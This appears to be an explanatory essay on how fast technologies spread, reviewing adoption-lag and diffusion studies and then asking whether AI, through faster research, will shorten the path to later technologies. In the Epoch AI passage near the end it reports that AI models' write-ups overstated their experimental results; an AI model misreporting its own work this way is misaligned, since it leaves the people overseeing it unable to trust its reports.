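Neumann suggests that adoption speeds up and slows down in waves. Early in a wave, products spread slowly because the systems they depend on don't exist yet. In 1902, for example, only one American household in 200 could afford electric wiring, so hardly anyone could have used a vacuum cleaner. Later products spread faster because homes already have wiring and customers are used to electrical goods. Then a new technology such as the computer arrives, and adoption slows again.

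This could explain why Toffler saw acceleration in 1970, since Young's appliances all ran on electricity and the later group arrived near the end of that wave. It could also explain why McGrath saw acceleration in 2013, late in the computer wave. In both cases, people would have remembered the recent acceleration and forgotten the slow start.

The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the period the chart covers includes only two waves and it is often unclear which one a product belongs to. Neumann puts the VCR at the end of the electrical wave, where fast adoption is expected. But Carlson (2011), in *diffusion of new technologies*, attributes its sudden success in the late 1970s to a change in its integrated circuits, which would make it an early product of the computer wave. A researcher with enough freedom to assign products to waves could fit almost any adoption speed into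 the pattern.

The same problem arises with ChatGPT, whose quick success Neumann attributes mainly to its low price and familiarity. If ChatGPT is a late product of the computer wave, its speed is normal and the next wave should start slowly. If it is the first product of an AI wave, its speed contradicts the theory that first products spread slowly.

Neumann accepts that faster communication has made adoption somewhat quicker over the past two centuries, because people hear about new products sooner. But news now travels almost instantly, so further improvements in communication can't speed up adoption much. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's method, which extends the trend without showing that its causes will continue.

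### Thirty-one household products

The most careful test of the claim is a statistical study by the marketing researcher Christophe Van den Bulte. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000) uses data on 31 electrical household goods sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. Van den Bulte thought the existing evidence for acceleration was thin and came from weak methods.

Van den Bulte fitted a logistic curve to each product's adoption and used the curve's steepness, k, as the measure of speed. He also estimated each product's ceiling, the share of households that would ever adopt it, so that a product with a low ceiling would not be mistaken for a slow one. The average k was about 0.48, at which a product takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The average k rose by about 0.09 per decade.

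The climb took an estimated 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of homes in 1946, and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. Speed therefore doubled in 34 years, a gradual acceleration of about 2% a year. At that rate, a forecaster who relied on products from ten years earlier would overestimate the length of the climb by less than a quarter.

Van den Bulte then looked for the causes. Over the period, Americans' purchasing power had grown, unemployment had risen and fallen, and the population and the kinds of products on sale had changed. Together these factors accounted for almost all the differences in speed, and once he had allowed for them, no trend over time remained. He concluded that there was no need to suppose people had become keener on new products.

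A change in the mix of new products can shorten the average adoption time even when no type of product spreads faster. Suppose kitchen appliances always take 12 years to spread and home electronics always take 6. If electronics go from one-quarter of new products to three-quarters, the average falls from 10.5 years to 7.5. Similarly, PCs and VCRs, which came in several competing standards, spread faster than most of the other products in the data, and both appeared late in the period.

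Neumann compared PCs only with radio and television, which were also among Van den Bulte's faster products, so his table conflicts less with the result for PCs than it seems to. The PC's speed is also less certain than that of radio or television. Well under half of American homes had a PC in 1996, so Van den Bulte had to estimate its ceiling from an unfinished curve. If that estimate was too low, the PC would seem to have approached its ceiling faster than it did.

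Some of the effect he attributes to income may come from something else that grew alongside it. Incomes rose over the same decades in which products and advertising changed, and 31 products is a small sample for separating their effects. But the result does show that the calendar year adds little to a forecast once the forecaster knows the buyers' incomes and the type of product.

Fast adoption also doesn't make a product important. The electric carving knife reached a third of American homes in about seven years. The blender took three times as long but is in far more homes today. According to Neumann, the knife was familiar and easy to try but not much better than an ordinary knife, so people bought it and then stopped using it.

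### The years before the curve begins

Van den Bulte's evidence supports the claim that, between the 1940s and 1980, American households took less and less time to adopt electrical goods that had already begun to sell. It doesn't cover the time these goods took to reach the first 5% of homes, because he measures from that point. It also doesn't cover technologies that firms buy, and Jovanovic and Rousseau's comparison suggests that firms took longer to adopt computers than electricity.

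That path can be long even for a product with a steep curve, and a chart of household ownership shows little of it. Amana's first microwave oven cost about $3,000 in 1947, and only businesses and a few wealthy households bought one. A $495 model for ordinary homes did not appear until 1967. Carlson dates the VCR's invention to 1952, two decades before the first cassette models went on sale to the public and more than 25 years before ownership began to rise quickly.

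A long wait may even help a product spread faster afterwards. Van den Bulte found that radio, television and mobile phones, which needed expensive networks of transmitters, spread faster than most products once they had reached 5% of homes. By then, companies had built much of the network, so new customers could use it at once. A forecaster who looked only at the period of rapid adoption would miss the years spent building the network.

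Halving the climb also shortens the total time from invention only slightly. The products that Agarwal and Bayus studied took an average of 44 years from invention to the point where sales took off. Adding a climb of 13.8 years brings the total to about 58 years, and cutting the climb to 6.9 years reduces that total by about 12%.

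## Two centuries of adoption data across countries

Economists have also collected broader records than those on American household goods, covering ships, railways, power stations, tractors and mobile networks in more than a hundred countries, with some starting around 1800. On this evidence, new technologies now reach most countries sooner and spread faster once they are on sale. But the improvement is gradual. In rich countries, the wait for a new technology halves about once a century, and the apparent jump since 1990 comes from three generations of mobile network.

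### Estimating when a technology arrived

Few countries recorded the year when someone there first used a tractor or sent a telegram. National statistics usually begin later, once a technology was common enough to be worth counting. Economists therefore have to estimate the year of arrival before they can calculate the adoption lag. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated it for 15 technologies in 166 countries from the shape of each country's usage curve.

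Their method relies on the fact that use of a new technology grows fastest just after it arrives. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(use) = a + ln(income) + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

Here t is the year, T is the year the technology arrived in the country, and income is the size of the country's economy. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The last term rises steeply just after T and then flattens, adding c/(t − T) to the yearly growth rate.

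Suppose b is 0.02, c is 1 and income is constant. Use then grows at a rate of about 22% a year five years after arrival, 12% after ten years and 4% after fifty. An economist who sees use growing at 12% can infer that the technology arrived ten years earlier, even if the country's data began only last year.

The height of the curve, a, does not affect the estimated date. Comin and Hobijn illustrate this with steam and motor ships in a 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. Japan had more of them than Argentina, but its fleet's growth slowed later than Argentina's, so the method dates the ships' arrival to 1901 in Japan and 1868 in Argentina. It gives 1959 for Nigeria and 1813 for the United States, a lag of 25 years from the first American steamboat patent in 1788.

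The accuracy of these dates depends on b and c being the same in every country, because Comin and Hobijn estimated both from American data and applied them everywhere else. The method fails if a country's records begin after its curve has flattened, or if something other than the age of the technology bends the curve. The equation fits Japan's shipping badly, for example, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole fleet.

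In the draft, nearly a third of the estimates put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded these and a few imprecise ones, leaving 836 of the 1,278 estimates. Some of the discarded estimates came from African countries that had gone through decolonisation or civil war, so the results describe countries with fairly orderly growth better than they describe others.

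### Earlier arrival and wider gaps in use

On average, technologies arrived in a country 45 years after their invention. This lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. In sub-Saharan Africa the telegraph arrived 30 years later than in the average country, and the telephone 10 years later, but the newest technologies in the data arrived only one or two years later.

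The adoption lag fell at almost the same rate for technologies invented before and after 1950. Adoption was already speeding up in the age of steamships and railways, so computers and post-war trade can't have started the trend.

Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that this trend cannot go on forever. The average lag for the internet, which they date to 1983, is about six years. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years a decade, the average would reach zero for technologies invented in about 1997 and would be negative for later ones, which is impossible. More recent studies avoid this problem by measuring the fall as a percentage.

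*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. With each later year of invention, the lag was 0.76% shorter in Western countries (including Japan) and 1.06% shorter elsewhere. Poorer countries were therefore catching up in how soon they got new technologies.

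Some countries that had adopted new technologies were falling behind in how much they used them. An older way of measuring adoption counts the share of firms or people that have a technology at all, so a company with one computer counts the same as a company with a computer on every desk. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) describes measures that also capture the amount of use. Uruguay had electricity long before 1990, but in that year it produced only as much per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years.

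In their 2017 study, Comin and Mestieri used the height of each curve, a, to compare how intensively countries used a technology, after allowing for differences in income and arrival date. Non-Western countries used the average technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. The gap was wider for newer technologies, with the estimated trend falling from 55% for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983.

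This gap in intensity may matter more for living standards than the date a technology arrives. In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in technology accounted for about three-quarters of this widening. If the gap in intensity had stayed at its early level, the model's income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. The simulation assumes that the 25 technologies are typical of all inventions of the two centuries, which nobody can check. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a technology's arrival as a sign that its economic effects are close.

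### The 2026 update

In 2026 Fink and two other economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, updated these estimates. They kept the method and added solar power, wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Their data cover 31 technologies in 139 countries, and the mean lag is 41 years.

They estimated how much the lag falls, in percentage terms, for each year later that a technology was invented. A rate like this can be converted into the number of years it takes for the lag to halve:

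halving time = ln(2) / rate

| Countries | Fall in lag per year of invention date | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.11% | 62 years |
| Advanced economies | 0.68% | 102 years |
| Developing economies | 1.22% | 57 years |

In the worldwide trend, the typical lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell from about 77 years for technologies invented in 1820 to 39 years for 1882, 19 for 1944 and 10 for 2006. A forecaster who uses a technology invented ten years earlier as a guide should therefore shorten its lag by about 10%, or 7% in an advanced economy.

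Even this adjustment is rough, because many technologies are far from the trend. The telegraph, invented in 1835, had a mean lag of 51 years, but tractors, which Fink and colleagues date to 1892, had a mean lag of 65 years. The year of invention explains 57% of the variation in lags in developing economies but only 20% in advanced economies, where companies develop most new technologies.

### The jump after 1990

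Fink and colleagues also split the technologies by date of invention. For those invented before 1990, the lag fell by 0.92% a year worldwide. For those invented later, it fell by 5.7% a year, which halves it every 12 years. In *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a post for general readers, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) write that "each generation of technology diffuses exponentially faster than the previous one" and that 4G "has spread globally in just 2 years".

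The group invented after 1990 consists only of 2G, 3G and 4G, with mean lags of 8, 7 and 2 years. The mean fell by about 1.3% a year from 2G to 3G, barely faster than the long-run trend, and by about 16% a year from 3G to 4G. Nearly all of the jump therefore comes from 4G. It was also unusually easy to introduce, because mobile operators could put 4G equipment on masts they already had and sell the service to customers who already had phones.

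The two-year figure is an average for only 32 of the 54 countries with 4G data, because Fink and colleagues discarded the other 22 estimates. A country that first got 4G in 2020 would have a lag of 11 years, but it would have only four annual figures by 2023, when the data end, too few to show a curve flattening. Slow countries are therefore likely to be missing from the average. The longest lags among the 32 are about four years.

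The 2G data begin in 2000, nine years after the first 2G network opened, so they often miss the fast early growth that the method needs. Fink and colleagues could use only 23 of the 110 estimates for 2G.

For advanced economies the evidence is weaker still. The lag appears to fall by 7% a year after 1990, but this estimate comes from 12 observations and its standard error is half as large as the estimate itself, so it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Fink and colleagues advise caution for the same reason.

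Without the mobile networks, there is still an acceleration, but it is slower. The rates for technologies invented before 1990 give halving times of 75 years worldwide and 122 years in advanced economies.

### What counts as the invention

The comparison between older and newer technologies also depends on which event counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues chose very different events for the technologies they added.

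| Technology | Event that counts as the invention | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Bell Laboratories makes a silicon cell, 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | General Motors develops a prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | 23 years |
| 2G | Commercial launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 years |
| 3G | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |

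The 56-year lag for solar power and the 2-year lag for 4G measure different things, though some of the difference between them is real. The solar figure includes the decades when the cells were too expensive for almost everyone, while the 4G figure leaves out the years engineers spent designing and testing it.

The date for electric cars is especially arbitrary. Drivers could buy them in the 1890s, so the lag could be more than 110 years. The data also start in 2010, and nearly every estimate puts their arrival within about three years of that date. The 37-year figure is therefore little more than the time between a 1973 prototype and the start of the modern market.

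The lag for the first mobile phones depends heavily on the invention date chosen. Fink and colleagues use 1973, the year of the first call from a handheld phone, and find a mean lag of 14 years, which puts the average arrival in 1987. Their method estimates the year of arrival, so a later invention date shortens the lag by the same number of years. Counting from the first commercial cellular network, as for 2G, 3G and 4G, gives a lag of 8 years, because that network opened in Japan in 1979.

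The lags for the four generations of mobile network are then 8, 8, 7 and 2 years, instead of 14, 8, 7 and 2. They do not clearly shorten until 4G. Even this comparison probably favours the newer networks, because the figures for the first phones measure the number of users, while those for 2G, 3G and 4G measure the number of people living within range of a signal. A network can cover a town before anyone there has bought a phone that works on it.

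The dates for older technologies are similarly inconsistent. Comin and Hobijn date electricity to the first commercial power station, the telegraph to its invention by Samuel Morse, and the steamship to a patent. These differences may largely cancel out over two centuries and many technologies, but they matter much more in a comparison of three mobile networks with all earlier technologies.

### Whether gaps in use have started to close

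Fink and colleagues also report that poorer countries have begun to catch up in how much they use new technologies. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap between poorer and richer countries grew by about 0.3% with each later year of invention. The gap narrowed for the three mobile networks, and developing economies appear to use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones.

This result also depends on the measure. The share of people within range of a signal cannot exceed 100%, so countries reach the same level once their networks are complete. Calls or data per person, by contrast, could keep rising in rich countries long after everyone had a signal. The method also adjusts for income, so a poor country with the same coverage as a rich one counts as the heavier user.

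The gap in use is still large. Developing economies use mobile phones about 43% as intensively as advanced economies, and the internet about 44%. These figures rely partly on an older database, so the gap may have narrowed since. The coverage data can't confirm this because they don't measure use.

### How fast technologies spread once they are on sale

Greene and colleagues avoided most of the dating problem by using another dataset, Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH), to measure diffusion time, the time a technology takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of use. They could calculate this from the steepness of the adoption curve alone, without knowing when the technology was invented. They needed the year of first sale only to see whether newer technologies spread faster, and a ten-year error matters little over almost three centuries.

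The 1,750 national records in the analysis cover 112 technologies. The fitted diffusion time falls from 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743 to 7.2 years for one first sold in 2011. The trend is clear, but much less of the evidence is about recent products than the 2011 end date suggests. Among the records with a known date of first sale, half are for technologies on sale by 1887, and three-quarters are for technologies on sale by 1936.

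The trend also gives little reason to expect a large change from one decade to the next. The steepness of a technology's adoption curve, k, rises by about 0.02 for each decade later that the technology went on sale. At the end of the period k is about 0.61, so another 0.02 would shorten the diffusion time from 7.2 years to about 7.0. A curved trend fits the data somewhat better than a straight one and implies that adoption has sped up more for the most recent technologies. But adoption speeds also vary more among recent technologies, so predictions for any one of them are less reliable.

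How fast a technology spreads depends heavily on its type. Greene and colleagues found that technologies spread faster if they were small, cheap, simple and short-lived, and needed little material for their price. The median k for each group can be converted into years.

| Type of technology | Median diffusion time |
|---|---|
| Simple | 23 years |
| Complex | 37 years |
| Standardised | 23 years |
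| Customised for each buyer | 40 years |
| Digital | 17 years |
| Infrastructure | 55 years |

These differences arise partly because a factory can make a million identical phones while engineers are still adapting one power station to its site. Short-lived products also give buyers more frequent chances to switch.

Greene and colleagues found that products that replaced an existing one spread more slowly, with a median of about 34 years against 20 for the others. They had expected the opposite, because customers would already know what the replacements were for. Among the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, however, replacements took less time to go from invention to widespread use. Both findings could be true, since a new kind of product may take longer to get its first customers but then spread faster because it has no established rival. The groups may also differ in other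 ways.

Greene and colleagues found that, among technologies of similar size and price, those that firms buy spread faster than those that individuals buy. When size and price are ignored, the technologies that individuals buy spread faster, but this seems to be because individuals mostly buy small, cheap things.

The best combination of characteristics explained at most 32% of the variation in speed. Country characteristics explained very little. For example, a measure of how well a government functions explained 2% on its own, and research spending had no significant effect. Two technologies of similar age, price and complexity can therefore spread at very different speeds for reasons outside the data, such as a subsidy, a ban or a sudden fall in price.

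### How robust the HATCH trend is

Greene and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack failed products and that the older technologies may be more complex and more radical than the newer ones. Before computers, statisticians tended to record only very important things, whereas companies now track minor products from the day they launch. The dataset includes both canals and podcasting, and comparing the two would show an enormous acceleration even if canals still took as long to build as ever.

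Greene and colleagues tested whether a changing mix of products explained the trend, as it partly did in Van den Bulte's study of household goods. They held price, material use and lifetime constant, one at a time, and newer technologies still spread faster in each case. None of these characteristics probably explains the whole trend by itself, but a combination of them could, or something harder to measure, such as how radical a technology is.

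They also tested whether the results depended on their choice of curve by trying the Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped too but rises quickly at first and takes longer to level off. They changed the rules for discarding poor fits, allowed for the length of each record, and looked separately at more recent technologies. The link between a later first sale and faster spread held in their main checks.

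One of the rules for discarding records may make the acceleration look smaller than it is. Greene and colleagues removed any curve with a k above 1 because they considered such rapid growth implausible. That excludes every diffusion time shorter than 4.4 years, and recent digital products are the most likely to spread that fast. The acceleration can also look larger than it is if the fitted ceiling for a young technology is too low, as it may have been for the PC in Van den Bulte's data. Nobody can tell which effect is larger until the unfinished curves level off.

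### The years before launch

Both kinds of study support the conclusion that successful technologies arrive in more countries sooner than they used to and spread faster after they go on sale. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence because adoption lags and diffusion times measure different things, although the studies include many of the same technologies. Neither kind of study shows that laboratory prototypes now become products sooner.

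HATCH can't be used to test this because its records begin when people start to use a technology. The adoption lags include some development time, but only for technologies dated from a prototype or a patent. The average lag can therefore fall just because researchers date more of the recent technologies from their launch.

The choice of start date would matter especially for chatbots. The adoption lag in many countries would be close to zero if counted from the release of ChatGPT, since anyone with an internet connection could open the website unless a government or the company blocked it. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's visits to generative AI services at launch, but only about 25% a month later. The lag would be 56 years if counted from ELIZA, the first chatbot.

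Comin and Hobijn's method can estimate when a successful product reached other countries, but not how many years passed between its demonstration and sale. Measuring that gap would require historical research on each technology, with the same dating rules throughout.

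## Whether AI shortens the path for later technologies

People developed and sold almost all the technologies in these records without help from AI. If AI can now do much of that work, later technologies will take less time than earlier ones did. By late 2026 AI had sped up some kinds of research, probably including research on AI itself. There is much less evidence that it brings other technologies into widespread use sooner.

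### Why the past might not apply

People who expect AI to shorten the path give three main reasons. AI can do research that used to depend on a limited number of trained people. Software costs almost nothing to copy, although running a large AI model still takes expensive computers. And billions of people already own a phone or computer they can use AI on.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI had already automated a major part of AI research. His evidence was that most of the people he met at leading companies wrote all their code with it.

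The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. AI can therefore find ideas that experts missed for generations. But once a proof has been checked, nobody has to manufacture, license or sell it, so we can learn little from mathematics about the later stages.

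Faster AI research would matter more, because better AI could then speed up work on other technologies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where it studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI.

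The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor about a year later. Anthropic may just have benefited later from the new method of training reasoning models. A one-time gain like this would not keep shortening the path to later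 technologies.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published another measure of progress, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it two-thirds has a loss of 0.41. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this ability to predict is the main source of a model's intelligence.

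Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This clear break in the trend supports the claim of an acceleration.

But the break may partly reflect catching up after slow years. A LessWrong user called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that one of its leaders described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If the fast months are partly making up for the slow years, the average fall over all four years would be a better guide to the pace of research than the rate since February. At the rates that Cotra and colleagues found, that average was roughly 0.05 a year.

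Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because o3 had more training after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved greatly. Overall AI progress was therefore not slow in the years when loss fell slowly, and the seven-fold figure overstates how much that progress has sped up.

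Together, these results make it likely that AI research has sped up, perhaps by a factor of two. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that such a speed-up already refutes the strongest versions of the objection that a shortage of computers for experiments would cancel out the benefit of extra AI researchers. He still thinks this shortage could slow progress later.

### Brooks's four time scales

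The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people make bad forecasts because they confuse four different speeds, which he describes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*.

| Time scale | What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype | An obscure idea starts to fill the business press | Often very quick |
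| Deployment at scale | A well-engineered product reaches mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Economic change | The technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use |

After the first solid demonstration, researchers often produce major improvements about every six months. Anyone who assumes the whole process moves at that speed will expect products and economic change far too early. Brooks's main software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Laboratories began developing in 1969. Commercial versions appeared about 15 years later. Linux, a free system modelled on Unix, followed in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks adds that in 1985 he and a French team independently published a method for robots to map their surroundings, which took about thirty years to start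 becoming practical.

A reader asked whether generative AI might shorten these periods to about ten years. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every technology in his essay, and that there was no reason to think AI was an exception.

He is right that such claims have a poor record, as the delays to self-driving cars showed. But past mistakes don't show whether AI has the new abilities its advocates describe, such as doing research, which steam engines and operating systems could not do. His 20-year minimum for software also fits badly with ChatGPT, which had more than a billion weekly users within four years of its release. The minimum fits firms better, since they have been slower than individuals to change how they work.

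Brooks also accuses his reader of wanting to live in a special time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by two other sceptics, accuses people of liking the sceptical view because they want it to be true. Both accusations may be right about some readers, but neither is evidence about how long anything will take.

### Human and organisational change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay that prompted the reply, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that where mistakes are dangerous, people start to use AI decades after its invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will.

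Their main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because researchers have to establish that a drug is safe and works. Unlike many sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could change their procedures. The rapid approval of mRNA vaccines is some evidence that regulators could, at least in an emergency. On this view, the delay is real but could be shortened, which is more useful to a forecaster than Brooks's position.

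They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. That would explain how AI could prove famous theorems in the same year that the papers it wrote for their test of open-ended research failed expert review.

### Where the delay moves

When AI speeds up one step, work can pile up at the next. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also spent a lot of time checking AI's output.

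Saving seven hours is a modest gain. If tasks that once took 47 hours now take 40, a scientist gets through about 17% more work. If all the work in an 18-year development stage sped up that much, the stage would shorten to a little over 15 years. It would shorten by less if laboratory tests caused most of the delay. The figures are also scientists' own estimates, from a study that Google helped to run.

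Other studies suggest that scientists don't yet use AI much for the steps that hold them up. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 scientists, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. *AI for Scientific Discovery* (Business Science Daily, 2026) reports that an Anthropic analysis of about 207,000 research sessions found that scientists used the company's AI most on tasks it already did well, rather than on the problems they considered hardest.

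The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a complete piece of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

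The test covered only one invention, and stronger models came out within weeks, but it is still useful because it measured something the benchmarks mostly don't measure. A company can develop AI faster by having it write code and run experiments, even if people still have to supply the most important ideas, but the speed-up could then level off once coming up with those ideas becomes the slowest step.

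### A two-stage calculation

A simple calculation shows how much faster research could shorten the total. In the sample of Gross and colleagues, the median technology took 18 years to get from invention to market and 18 more to reach widespread use. If AI makes development a times as fast and market growth b times as fast, the total is

total years = 18/a + 18/b

| Development | Market growth | Total |
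|---|---|---|
| Same speed | Same speed | 18 + 18 = 36 years |
| 3 times as fast | Same speed | 6 + 18 = 24 years |
| Instant | Same speed | 0 + 18 = 18 years |
| 3 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 6 + 12 = 18 years |
| 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 6 + 9 = 15 years |
| 3 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 6 + 6 = 12 years |

If development and market growth each take half the total time, tripling the speed of development cuts the total by a third, and making development instant cuts it by only half. Once development is three times as fast, making market growth 1.5 times as fast saves as much additional time as making development instant. Forecasters who expect AI to transform research should therefore still put most of their effort into estimating how AI will affect market growth.

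The first stage may not speed up evenly either. Suppose half of its 18 years is spent on physical tests that AI can't speed up, such as waiting to see whether a battery wears out. Tripling the speed of the other half would shorten the stage to 12 years, not 6, and the total to 30. Even if AI did that half instantly, 9 years of testing and 18 years of market growth would remain.

How much time faster research could save also depends on the technology. LCD televisions took 5 years to reach the market and 15 more to reach widespread use, so instant development would have saved only a quarter of the time. Gas power stations took 41 years to reach the market and 5 more to reach widespread use. Instant development would not have saved all 41 years, because European restrictions on gas lasted for 15 of them and faster research would not have lifted those restrictions.

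AI could speed up the second stage by making products cheaper to build, teaching people to use them, and helping firms reorganise their work. The effect should be largest for software that, like ChatGPT, people can use on devices they already own. Few other products have this advantage. A new type of power station, for example, needs a site, a permit and a grid connection, and AI would have to speed up all three to shorten the wait by much.

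### Forecasters' dates

Forecast dates for human-level AI have moved much closer, but this shows only a change in expectations. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Almost all of the change came between the last two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

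The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. That was 48 years earlier than in 2022, but still 69 years later than the answer about every task. Quoting only one of the 2023 dates gives a misleading picture of what researchers expect.

In 2020, forecasters on the platform Metaculus typically expected general AI in about 50 years. By early 2025, they gave even odds that it would arrive by 2031. The Metaculus question defines general AI by a list of tests, including assembling a model car, so the date isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' figures.

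The newest forecasts mostly concern a different event, the automation of AI research. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa described a simple model in METR's *Notes* that put 99% automation at about 2032. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal data and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Davidson also moved to earlier dates after METR's report. Much of the change seems to come from surprise at the measured speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about two.

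Forecasts can move later too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than before, despite good arguments for expecting a much larger jump. A change in forecasts, in either direction, doesn't show that technological development has sped up or slowed down.

A forecast that human-level AI will arrive very soon can still imply a long development time. Alan Turing proposed a way to test whether machines can think in 1950. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, it would have taken 77 years from that proposal, longer than any of the 13 technologies in Gross and colleagues' sample took to go from invention to widespread use.

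OpenAI asked 250 scientists to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that these expectations do not show whether AI has sped up research. Finding out would require comparing the dates of actual discoveries.

### How much weight to give past cases

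A forecaster does not have to choose between the past and the evidence about AI. One way to combine them is to estimate a probability from each and take a weighted average:

chance = w × (chance from past cases) + (1 − w) × (chance if AI changes the pattern)

Here w is the forecaster's confidence that past cases still apply. Suppose the forecaster is estimating the chance that a new technology that eventually succeeds will reach widespread use within 20 years of its invention. Only one of Gross and colleagues' 13 technologies (about 8%) did so. Someone who thinks AI has made past cases irrelevant might say 80%.

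| Weight on past cases | Chance of widespread use within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 20% | 66% |

The weight given to past technologies matters more here than any detail of the historical sample. Brooks would put it close to 100%, since he sees no reason to treat AI as an exception. Kapoor and colleagues' argument supports a high weight for the stages that depend on organisations, and a lower one where regulators and firms have changed how they work. Todd's extrapolation gives past technologies almost no weight, but it would be a mistake to apply that weight to a new kind of battery, because his extrapolation concerns AI research, which has no customers to persuade and no factories to build.

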